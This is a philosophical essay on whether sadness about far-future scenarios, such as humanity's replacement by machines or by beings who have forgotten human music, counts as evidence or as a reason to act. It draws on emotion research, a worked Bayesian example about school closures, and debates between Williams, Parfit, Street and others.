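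Sadness may be most useful when a person has noticed something but cannot yet put it into words. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, points out that because emotions can persist despite our judgements, they can also help us correct poor ones. Tappolet gives the example of someone who feels afraid on a street at night despite judging that there is nothing to fear. The fear may be right. In a case from *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions* (2021), a woman has learned that "a woman's place is in the home", and her persistent dissatisfaction leads her to question it. At that stage she may not have a rival theory, or even a word for what is wrong, and she might have had to wait a long time for one before taking her dissatisfaction seriously.

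If a retired teacher says that the plan to close her school makes her sad but she can't say why, the council should not ignore her. It should ask her more questions, visit the school and look at the new timetable. If a thorough search finds nothing wrong with the plan, the council has some reason to think that she is sad only because she is attached to the school, although she may be sensing a real loss that the search missed.

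We can also ask what sadness is evidence of. Milona argues in *What "Values" Are Emotions About?* that emotions present us with our own reasons to do things. On this view, a hiker's fear presents the possibility that a bear will maim him as a reason for him to get away. On a rival view Milona considers, fear is about what is fearsome to the person who is afraid. The deep end of a pool may be fearsome to a weak swimmer but not to a lifeguard. Both views tie emotions to the person who has them, and he argues against impartialism, on which emotions can be about values that aren't tied to that person. If either view is right, Ruth's sadness that nobody will remember her town might show her something about her own position without showing that the future is bad for the people living then, or bad from anyone else's point of view. Her sadness could also reveal something different, namely what she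 cares about.

### Whether sadness adds a reason to act

Evidence that something is bad can support acting against it, but some philosophers have thought that emotions themselves provide reasons for action. In *Craving the Right*, Greenspan (2011) recalls that she originally wanted to show that emotions could provide reasons, against a widespread tendency to treat them as "blind" causes of action. Mary Carman defended the opposite conclusion in *How Emotions do not Provide Reasons to Act* (Philosophia, 2018).

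One way to support Carman's conclusion uses the harmless pill from the discussion of unhappiness. The teacher knows that the bus ride will exhaust the youngest children, which is a reason to speak against the plan. Suppose that she is sad about it and takes the pill to relieve her sadness. If her sadness had been a second reason to speak, she would now have less reason to do so, even though the ride is just as long. That seems wrong. Her sadness gave her a reason to relieve it, but she could do that by taking the pill, without speaking against the plan.

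People can still act on their emotions. Carman (2020), in *Emotionally guiding our actions*, argues that someone who acts emotionally also cares, and can therefore treat the consideration behind the emotion as a reason that other reasons might outweigh. In the teacher's case, that consideration is the bus ride. She can act out of sadness and for a good reason, as long as she doesn't count the sadness as a second reason.

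### Counting the same fact twice

An example with invented numbers can show how sadness might be evidence at one stage and superfluous later. Suppose that 2,000 villages have closed their schools, and that half of the closings were bad and half harmless. A council that knows nothing else about the next plan to close a school should give it a 0.5 chance of being bad. Suppose also that the local teacher was sad about the plan in 80% of the bad cases and 40% of the harmless ones.

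The council now learns that the teacher is sad. Teachers were sad about 800 of the bad closings and 400 of the harmless ones, so 800 out of 1,200 sad cases were bad. In the usual notation,

P(bad | sad) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

The council should therefore raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. If it had learned instead that the teacher was not sad, it should have lowered the estimate to 0.25, because only 200 of the 800 remaining closings were bad. People who offer their sadness as evidence tend to forget that a lack of sadness is evidence too. If Ruth's sadness about one future counts against it, her lack of sadness about another should count at least a little in that other future's favour.

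Next, the council checks the bus routes. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 bad closings gave the children a long ride, and only 100 of the harmless ones did. Teachers were sad about 85% of the plans with a long ride and 35% of the others, and these rates were the same whether the closing turned out bad or harmless. The 2,000 closings then divide up like this:

| | Bad | Harmless | Share bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
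| Long ride, teacher sad | 765 | 85 | 90% |
| Long ride, teacher not sad | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| No long ride, teacher sad | 35 | 315 | 10% |
| No long ride, teacher not sad | 65 | 585 | 10% |

Once the council knows that the ride is long and has weighed that fact properly, its estimate should be 0.9, and learning that the teacher is sad should not change it. Her sadness is as strong as before, but it was evidence only about the ride, which the council already knows about. If the council doubled the odds again because she is sad, they would rise from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 0.95, and the council would have counted the ride twice.

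The result assumes that, for a given bus ride, teachers are no more likely to be sad about bad closings than about harmless ones. If their sadness also responded to something else, such as whether the village would drift apart, it would still be some evidence that the closing was bad after the council had checked the buses. The objection is therefore right only about someone who has weighed everything the sadness responds to.

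The easiest way to detect double counting is to ask the teacher why she is sad and compare her answers with the facts the council has already weighed. If she mentions only the ride, the council should not count her sadness as well. The council can also ask whether she would still be sad if the ride took five minutes. If she would, she may be responding to something the council hasn't weighed, or she may simply be sad. It can also ask whether anyone who knew about the ride would have expected her to be sad. If not, her sadness is a better reason to look for new facts.

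The council could make the same mistake with several people. If ten teachers are sad, and the council treats each teacher's sadness as doubling the odds, it will arrive at odds of 1,024 to one. That would be reasonable only if each teacher's sadness were independent evidence. If all ten read the same notice and were sad about the same sentence in it, the council has learned little more than it would have from one of them. Similarly, when many people feel sad after reading the same paragraph about the far future, their sadness is little more evidence than one reader's would be.

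Ruth double-counts if she gives full weight to the fact that nothing in the empty future has any experience, and then adds that the future is sad as a further reason to think it bad. With the populated future, she might list the missing music and the forgotten town, decide that they don't matter very much, and find that she is much sadder than those losses can explain. That extra sadness would be worth investigating, but she has no record of 2,000 futures from which to work out how often the futures that sadden her are bad, and in psychology experiments, feelings have misled people's judgements.

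Even a good track record might not make sadness good evidence. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that reliability alone doesn't let emotions justify beliefs, just as a clairvoyant whose hunches come true may still not be justified in trusting them. Harrison bases justification instead on emotional competence that people develop through learning. The retired teacher has had thirty years at the school to develop that competence, but nobody has had comparable practice with the far future.

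## How far sadness can be trusted as evidence

Psychologists have studied how feelings mislead people about more everyday matters than the far future. Ruth's sadness might have a cause unrelated to the future she is reading about. It might also barely change with the size of the loss, or depend on a wrong guess about how living through the change would feel. The evidence for these errors varies a lot in quality, and the most famous experiment has not held up well.

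### Rain in Illinois

In the early 1980s the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers phone students at the University of Illinois and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. Some calls took place on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, and others after rain and low cloud had returned for several days. The interviewers pretended to be calling from out of town. They didn't mention the weather to some students, asked others in passing about the local weather, and told the rest that the study was about how weather affects mood.

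Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people judge their lives partly by how they feel at the time, so they can mistake a low mood caused by rain for dissatisfaction with their lives, and that they discount this mood once someone mentions the weather. Their 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, also describes an experiment in which 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and wrote about a happy or sad event in their lives. Recalling a sad event made students less satisfied with life, but not if the experimenters had told them that the room tended to depress people.

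This would be a good reason for Ruth not to judge a future in a wet week. But the weather experiment had only 84 participants, about fourteen for each combination of weather and question, and its effect was suspiciously large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points he cites between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. He also describes a study that matched weather records to some 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found basically no effect. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, studied over a million Americans and found that most daily weather conditions had no relation to how satisfied people were. According to Simonsohn, they also checked for effects of unusual weather, such as the first sun of spring, and found no larger effect.

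Other psychologists retested the more general claim that a passing mood changes how satisfied people say they are with life. Their nine studies had 118 to 401 participants each, about 2,000 in all. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in earlier research.

Simonsohn points out that the weather results don't refute the theory that people use moods as information. The large surveys didn't measure mood, and if rain hardly changes anyone's mood, it can't do much to their judgements either. But somebody who tells Ruth that she finds the future sad only because it's raining has very little evidence. People may know their own lives too well for a mood to sway them much, and a mood might have more influence on Ruth's opinion of a future she knows almost nothing about, but none of these studies tested that.

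Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, argued that people are less likely to misread an emotion than a mood, because someone who is angry usually knows what they are angry about. They thought anger might affect unrelated judgements most after it had faded into an irritation with no obvious source. If sadness works the same way, Ruth's sadness is more likely to affect her unrelated judgements a week after the funeral than on the day itself.

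She also can't correct for a low mood by assuming that it makes everything look worse. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of such research, describes an experiment in which students spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The unpleasant room lowered their satisfaction with life as a whole but raised their satisfaction with their own housing, presumably because their housing looked good by comparison. A miserable week might likewise make the populated future look better to her.

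### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The strength of Ruth's sadness can show how bad a future is only if her sadness grows with the size of the loss. A well-known survey about birds suggests that it might not. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that wire-net covers would prevent the deaths. They wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for the covers. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the covers would save. The last column below shows the average payment per bird saved.

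| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

At 4 cents a bird, saving 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000. The shoppers offered $88, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. These figures leave out 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or rejected the question. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It expected officials to use this kind of survey to put a price on the damage, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced what they studied or how.

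People may have had sensible reasons to offer similar amounts. A reader commenting on the blog post *Scope Insensitivity* imagines being willing to spend $100 to save ten swans. At the same rate, saving 100,000 swans would cost a million dollars, which the reader doesn't have. Limited money explains why payments can't rise forever, but most households that offer $25 could presumably afford $50. Respondents also read in the questionnaires that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. Someone who mainly wants the population to survive could reasonably see little difference between the versions.

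One survey also doesn't settle how people usually respond to scale. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review that defends such surveys against their critics, counts more than thirty tests that used separate groups of people. In a later study, *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups were willing to pay significantly more to protect more wildlife. People who were asked about both the smaller and the larger amount were not, which is strange because only they could compare the two.

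Desvousges and colleagues measured payments rather than sadness, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman offered an explanation that connects the two. He suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their feeling about that picture largely determines what they offer. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Likewise, if Ruth pictures one dark star with machines around it, she may be no sadder to learn that there are a billion such stars. Her sadness could still be some evidence that something has been lost, but it would be very poor evidence of how much. She would do better to work that out from the numbers.

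### Guessing how one would feel

People who call a future sad sometimes mean that they would be miserable living in it, or that everybody will be heartbroken when it comes. Both are predictions about feelings, and the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued that such predictions tend to be exaggerated.

In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after their university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. The comparison is imperfect, because one group made the predictions and another reported the outcomes. Gilbert and Wilson proposed that people mispredict because they overlook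 how well they make sense of bad events and recover from them.

They also found that people focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. In experiments from 2000, college football fans predicted how they would feel in the days after a game. Fans who had first written down how they would spend a future day, including classes, meals and time with friends, made less extreme predictions.

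Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this apparent exaggeration came from how researchers worded their questions. People predicted how they would feel *about* an event, but researchers later asked how they felt in general. When the later question was also about the event, the predictions were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias was real and that the critics had overlooked relevant studies. Both sides could accept that someone might feel as bad as she expected whenever she thinks about a loss, but think about it less often than she expected.

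This dispute bears most directly on how much unhappiness a future would cause. If 8 billion people each predict nine hours of sadness about the populated future, the true total is probably smaller, because most of them will soon be thinking about other things. The dispute matters less to the claim that Ruth's sadness is evidence, since she is sad now and isn't predicting anything. But part of her sadness may come from imagining herself in that future, missing the music. She should then do what the football fans did and think about what else would happen that day. Even a perfect forecast of her own feelings there would be weak evidence of the inhabitants' feelings, since they never had the music.

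### What people say about human extinction

The experiments closest to Ruth's case concern human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The first step, from no deaths to 80%, involves far more deaths than the second, from 80% to 100%, but only the second ends humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second step made the bigger difference in how bad the outcome was.

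They gave each group a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third group read the original version, were reminded to think about the long-term consequences, and were told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. A fourth read that any survivors' descendants would eventually live in a far better world. The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The percentages below cover only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

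| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths, with no reminder | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Deaths, with long-term reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Deaths, with a wonderful future at stake | 77% | 67% |

A few sentences about the long term doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people who aren't reminded of the long term focus on the victims, for whom they feel strongly, and neglect what would have come later. The sterility version supports this because, like Ruth's examples, it involves no killing. But in the American sample, the difference between this version and the one without a reminder was not quite statistically significant.

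The results show that someone's first answer can leave out the long term altogether, and Ruth's first reaction to a paragraph about the year 12,000 might leave out just as much. They don't establish that the reminder corrected a mistake. Some participants may only have noticed what the experimenters wanted them to consider. Half of the British group still thought the first step bigger, and they may have understood the reminder but thought that people who never exist lose nothing. The experiments also recorded judgements and didn't measure sadness, so any claim about how far feelings produced the answers is partly an inference.

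More recent surveys have had similar results for extinction in general. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. Most participants had assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought painful extinction was worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad.

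Some questions mentioned advanced AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the main questions didn't cover whether it would matter if AI systems with experiences of their own lived on afterwards. The wording, "no human being will ever live anymore", fits both an empty future and one populated by such systems. So these majorities aren't evidence of what the public thinks about being replaced by other minds, and Ruth can't use them to confirm that she is right to be sadder about one future than the other.

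### Whether evolution discredits the feeling

Some philosophers would distrust Ruth's sadness even if she had her facts right and was in an ordinary mood. They argue that natural selection shaped such feelings because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that this gives us no reason to expect the feelings to show what is good or bad.

The best-known version started with dilemmas about runaway trolleys. Most people think it acceptable to flip a switch that diverts a trolley away from five people and towards one. Far fewer think it acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though the numbers are the same. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like the switch. People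 who approved of harms like the push also seemed to take longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a feeling first.

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that evolution explains why pushing someone to their death horrifies us more than killing them by throwing a switch. Our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed a strong emotional reaction against that kind of violence but not against throwing a switch. Singer saw no moral importance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, and concluded that we should disregard the extra horror we feel at pushing.

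Somebody could make a similar argument about Ruth. People who grieved at the thought of losing their children and their group presumably took better care of them, and so left more descendants. Guy Kahane set out the general form of such arguments in 2011. Adapted to her case, it says:

1. Evolution explains why Ruth feels that a future without her kind would be a loss.
2. Evolution would have given her this feeling whether or not such a future is bad.
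3. So her feeling does not justify her in believing that the future is bad.

Selim Berker replied to Greene and Singer in 2009. He first questioned the response-time finding, which depended heavily on a few easy dilemmas in which nearly everybody quickly rejected the harm. His main objection would apply even if the data were flawless. Singer's argument needs the premise that it doesn't matter morally whether one kills at close range, and neither brain scans nor evolutionary theory can establish that. Singer reached the premise by thinking about the cases, so he relied on another moral intuition. Once he has the premise, he no longer needs the neuroscience. Berker added that evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that saving five is better than saving one.

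Ruth could reply in the same way. If someone has an argument that the end of her kind is no loss, she should hear it, but the story about our ancestors adds little to it. Without such an argument, the story doesn't show that her sadness is wrong.

Sharon Street's 2006 argument against realists, who think that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, covers calm judgements as much as emotional ones. Natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with the independent truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were anywhere near it. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived better because they grasped the truth about value. Street answered that biology has a better explanation: parents who value their children's survival leave more descendants, whether or not that survival is valuable.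 She concluded that realism is false, and that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value. On her view, there is no independent truth about value that Ruth's feelings could fail to match.

Kahane argued that it is hard to use evolution to discredit only some feelings. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains grief, since animals that didn't mind being injured would not have survived long. A hedonist who dismisses Ruth's sadness because evolution produced it has to explain why the same argument doesn't discredit his belief that pain is bad. If it does, he has no basis for comparing the two futures.

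Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that selection would hardly favour equal concern for complete strangers, so the principle of universal benevolence probably comes from reason and escapes the evolutionary argument. Kahane replied in 2014 that benevolence depends on beliefs about what is good or bad for people, such as the belief that suffering is bad. He argued that if the evolutionary argument defeats partiality towards one's own family, it also defeats that belief, and if the belief can be defended, so can partiality. This seems a fair objection to using evolution to discount Ruth's sadness but not the utilitarian's calculations.

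A more modest worry remains after these replies. Whatever its function, sadness evolved among people who lost relatives, friends and homes within a single lifetime. It may well be a fairly reliable guide to the loss of a village school but an erratic one to the loss of a galaxy. That is a reason to check it more carefully in unusual cases, and it doesn't depend on any general doubt about whether people can know what is good.

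### Checking a particular sadness

Ruth can start by imagining that the empty future covers one star, then a billion, or that it lasts a century, then for ever. If she is equally sad each time, she should stop using the strength of her feeling to compare futures. But thinking about numbers may change less than she expects. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Answering about the city first lowered the median answer about extinction from 20% to 9.5%, yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it with problems like healthcare and homelessness. So if Ruth revises her estimate of a loss, she should also check whether her overall verdict has changed, and whether it should.

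Ruth can next change the description. The titanium cubes are memorable, and perhaps a little insulting, so a duller version would say only that nothing in the region has any experience. If her sadness disappears with the cubes, she may have been reacting to the absurdity of the machines' goal. Or the dull version may have failed to make her take in what is missing, as happens to a bored student. To tell which, she could imagine an equally vivid scene from the populated future, in which one of the paperclip makers shows a friend the clip it has worked on all week and the friend is delighted. If that single scene cheers her up completely, much of her reaction to both futures came from how vividly they were described.

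Waiting helps Ruth tell whether her sadness came from a passing mood. She can write down what saddens her about the future, wait a month, and reread the description of that future before looking at her notes. If the same thing saddens her again, the funeral is less likely to be the cause. But it would be a mistake to wait until she feels nothing and conclude that nothing was wrong, because people also get used to real losses. A widow may laugh again two years after her husband's death, even though his death was a real loss.

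Finally, she should ask whether unfamiliarity alone would have made her as sad. In the case of the empty future, she can imagine replacing the machines with something she likes, such as meadows and rivers on a thousand planets with no animals, where nothing has any experience either. If she is content with that future, the lack of experience probably wasn't what saddened her about the machines.

The populated future needs a different comparison, because its inhabitants differ from Ruth in so many ways. She can imagine human descendants a thousand years from now who have also forgotten her town and replaced her music with something she would find unlistenable. If they sadden her just as much, her sadness may be about change in general, and she can ask how she feels about changes that have already happened. A villager in 1300 who read a description of a modern city might well have wept at the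 empty churches and the neighbours who don't know each other's names. He would have been right about some of that, so Ruth shouldn't dismiss everything on her list just because it is new. She could ask which losses she would still mind if she had grown up without what was lost.

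## Whether caring about an outcome is enough to give a reason

In an example from an online forum, someone does martial arts for exercise and self-defence, then works out that jogging to work and carrying Mace would provide both in less time. If the thought of giving up martial arts still makes them sad, they probably have another reason for doing it that they hadn't admitted to themselves. Perhaps they think it's cool. They can then take that reason into account, and may still decide to jog.

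Ruth could learn something from her sadness in the same way. Suppose she has corrected her facts, waited a month, and written down that she wants whoever lives in the far future to be healthy, clever and happy. The populated future has all of that, and she is still sad. She must want something she hasn't written down, and after some thought she decides that it is human music. She can now say that caring about the music gives her a reason to want it to last, and she no longer needs to claim that her sadness shows the future to be bad.

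### From sadness to caring

Bennett Helm argued in *Emotional Reason* (2001) that caring about something is largely a pattern of emotions centred on it. A man who cares about the village school's bell will be afraid when he hears of thieves, relieved when they leave it alone, and angry with anyone who drops it. Each of these feelings commits him to the others. If he lies awake worrying about the bell and feels nothing when he hears that it is safe, then either his worry was out of place or he was wrong to think he cared about the bell. This fits Carman's claim that people who act on an emotion also care.

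On this account, a single pang of sadness is weak evidence of caring. The martial artist may just hate quitting, and might be equally sad to drop a bookkeeping class. Ruth can ask herself whether she would be relieved to hear that the paperclip makers had kept a choir, or angry with whoever wiped the last recordings. If she feels something about the music only when she reads that one description, she probably cares about it less than she thought.

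In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) holds that emotions express a person's cares and commitments, and that whether they are fitting depends partly on who has them. He says that fear fits an attacking bear if the hiker still has a lust for life. He opposes the view that emotions represent their objects as good or bad and are fitting simply when they do so accurately. Beliefs and perceptions can already represent the bear as dangerous, so he doubts that we need to suppose that fear does too.

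Whether an emotion is fitting depends on the person's whole evaluative outlook, not only on the care that the emotion expresses. Suppose Ruth has also believed since she was sixteen that every generation should make its own music. On Pál-Wallin's view, that commitment bears on whether her sadness about the populated future is fitting, and may well count against it. So she can't show that her sadness is fitting just by naming one thing she cares about. He also suggests that sentimental value is a relation between a person and a thing, which seems right about the school bell.

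If an emotion's fit depended only on the person's outlook, a thoroughly cruel man's enjoyment of somebody's pain would be fitting, because it expresses his outlook perfectly. Pál-Wallin says that facts about the person are only part of what makes an emotion fitting, so his view allows a further condition, and he needs one to exclude the cruel man's enjoyment.

### Hume's finger

Even if Ruth's sadness expresses what she cares about, her caring may not give her a reason. Subjectivists about reasons think it does, because they hold that people's reasons ultimately depend on what they want or care about. Objectivists hold that things themselves give people reasons, whatever those people want. For example, an objectivist might say that everyone has a reason to avoid agony because of what it is like.

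Subjectivists often trace their view to David Hume. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to ...". He added that it is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Hume thought that a passion, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, doesn't represent anything and so can't misrepresent anything. Few philosophers would now say this about sadness, since people are sad *about* things. He allowed that grief or joy can be unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, he said, the judgement is at fault and not the passion. On his view, if Ruth is right that the music will disappear, her grief isn't unreasonable.

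But in Hume's view reason can't justify her grief either. His remark implies that it isn't contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but not that the man has a reason to destroy the world. Subjectivism requires the further claim that what people want gives them reasons.

### Gin, petrol and the Wingraves

Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of that addition. In *Internal and external reasons* he started from a simple model, on which people have a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of their desires, and then corrected it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams denied that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are missing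 some fact.

Williams called everything that can move a person their "motivational set", or S. It contains loyalties, projects and "patterns of emotional reaction" as well as desires, and none of these need be selfish. S also changes as people deliberate. They may work out how to fit two aims into one afternoon, decide what would count as an entertaining evening, or imagine an outcome in enough detail that they start or stop wanting it.

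An *internal* reason is one that depends on something in S. An *external* reason would hold whatever was in S, and Williams doubted that there are any. His example came from a Henry James story about Owen Wingrave, whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might insist that there is a reason for him to join all the same. Williams's argument against them goes roughly as follows:

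1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, he must be able to act on it, so it must be able to explain his joining.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. An external reason doesn't depend on his motives, so it can't explain his joining unless he comes to believe in it and the belief moves him.
3. He must come to believe in it by deliberating correctly. Being carried away by his family's speeches doesn't count.
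4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If those motives could lead him to join, the reason was internal all along, and if they couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

Objectivists tend to resist the last two steps. John McDowell argued that someone might come to see a reason through something more like conversion than deliberation, and might still be seeing the matter correctly. There is also some dispute about what Williams's argument was. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* identifies four variants of the standard reading, finds weaknesses in all of them, and suggests that readers have widely misunderstood him. A good objection to the four steps above may therefore not apply to the argument Williams actually made.

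Suppose Ruth tells a neighbour who never listens to music that he has a reason to oppose the populated future. Williams thought that people who say this are often being optimistic about what is already in the other person's S. Ruth may believe that her neighbour would mind if he really pictured a world without the hymns from his father's funeral. If she is right, she can show him a reason he already has by describing that world accurately, and making him sad may be part of how she does it. If he pictures that world and still does not mind, she can fairly call him a philistine, but Williams would say that calling him irrational is "bluff".

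### An urge to turn on radios

Williams's argument shows at most that people have no reasons without some suitable motive, not that every motive gives a reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear the news or a tune, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn thought this urge gives him no reason at all to turn the radios on, and most people would agree.

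A subjectivist can reply that the man has an urge but doesn't care about anything. He wouldn't worry about radios in other towns, or grieve if somebody smashed one. Ruth's feelings about music are connected in the way Helm described, so she has more than an urge. This seems a good reply, and it implies that her sadness is part of what makes her concern a case of caring.

The harder case is a man who cares wholeheartedly about counting the blades of grass on a lawn, and who grieves when he loses count. (John Rawls used a similar example for another purpose.) A subjectivist will say that he has a reason to count the grass and that the rest of us don't share it. An objectivist will say that he may have a reason to do what he enjoys, but that the number of blades gives him none. Intuitions differ, and neither side has much to say that would persuade the other.

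Most objectivists think that music, unlike grass, is worth caring about, so they will probably agree that Ruth has a reason to want it to last and disagree only about where the reason comes from. Her claim that somebody ought to remember her town depends more heavily on subjectivism if the town was dull and she merely happens to love it.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit argued against subjectivism using the opposite case, in which people don't care about something but seem to have a reason to. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagined knowing that he would later be in agony and having no desire to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation. The agony also wouldn't interfere with anything else he wanted. Subjectivism seems to imply that he would have no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thought everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, so he concluded that subjectivism is false.

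In the earlier *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational.

Sharon Street defended the man in 2009. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, she distinguished two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged. His earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict, and the earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. In the other, he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, though it then becomes doubtful whether he is in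 agony. Street argued that if we imagine such a person as perfectly coherent rather than confused, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake.

Her reply is convincing about the man who never minds pain on Tuesdays, but less so about the man who will be screaming on Tuesday morning and angry that the operation was booked for that day. It is hard to believe that the second man had no reason on Monday to book it for Wednesday instead.

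David Sobel argued in 2011 that subjectivists can agree with Parfit about the man. People in agony dislike it, by definition, and Sobel counts disliking something as a kind of desire, so on Tuesday the man will have a reason to avoid the pain. Sobel adds that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that this principle transfers too much to the present. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. The principle seems to require him to start working towards that fortune today, even though he doesn't now see the attraction of that life. Pointing out that he and the rich man are the same person doesn't help, because his birthday in ten years will also be his own, and he needn't celebrate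 it this year.

Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes count now. People are often wrong about what they currently care about. A young hiker who jumps around on cliff edges may say he doesn't care whether he spends his life in a wheelchair, but he may well be wrong about himself, much as the martial artist was. Shemmer argues that because people make such mistakes, they are sometimes justified in treating their future reasons as having authority now.

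Unlike these people, Ruth does care. If Parfit's cases succeed, they show that someone can have a reason without caring, but her caring could still give her one. The cases do affect how she should defend herself. An objectivist will ask her what makes the music worth preserving, whereas a subjectivist will ask only whether she would still care about it if she had no false beliefs and had imagined the populated future properly.

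### If the caring could be changed

Suppose a doctor offers Ruth a treatment that would stop her caring about human music. This differs from the pill against sadness, which left people's other attitudes alone.

For some wants, such a treatment would be as good as satisfaction. A smoker might be delighted to lose his craving for a cigarette, and he would lose his reason to smoke too. But Ruth wants the music to last, and the treatment would only stop her minding that the concert halls were silent.

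Suppose three futures differ only in what happens to human music and how people feel about it. In the first, music survives and people love it. In the second, it has died out and people miss it. In the third, it has died out and nobody misses it. If Ruth wanted only that nobody have unmet wishes about music, she would rank the first and third futures equally. But she cares about the music itself, so she ranks the first above the other two. The third may still be better than the second, because nobody in it is unhappy about the loss. The populated future resembles the third, so the fact that its inhabitants won't miss anything doesn't answer her objection to it.

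A subjectivist therefore has to distinguish when Ruth has a reason from the times that reason is about. Many subjectivists are what Shemmer calls currentists, who think that only a person's present desires are a basic source of reasons. In their view, Ruth has her reason only while she cares about the music. But she can care now about what happens when she is dead and nobody feels as she does, just as people who write wills care about what happens after they die.

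After the treatment, Ruth would have no reason of this kind to preserve the music, and she wouldn't be making a mistake. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to take the treatment today. Her present concern counts against taking it, because the music would have one fewer defender. She might have other reasons to take it, for instance if grief about the far future were ruining her life.

On Sobel's principle, if the treatment would also make Ruth love paperclips, she seems to have a reason to start collecting them now. Old desires raise a related problem, since a man who wanted as a child to become a fireman doesn't thereby have a reason to join the fire brigade at forty. Sobel deals with the fireman by counting only desires about the moment at which the person has them. Shemmer replies that most of what people want for its own sake lies in the future, even if it is only going dancing tonight.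 Sobel's restriction would also exclude Ruth's present wish that the music last another thousand years.

Someone might worry about losing all their concerns at once. Street has suggested that if things matter because we care about them, then "nothing matters" would become true only if we fell into a state of mind in which we cared about nothing. It isn't a truth that we might discover to our dismay while we still care about things. Her precautions against falling into that state include eating and sleeping properly.

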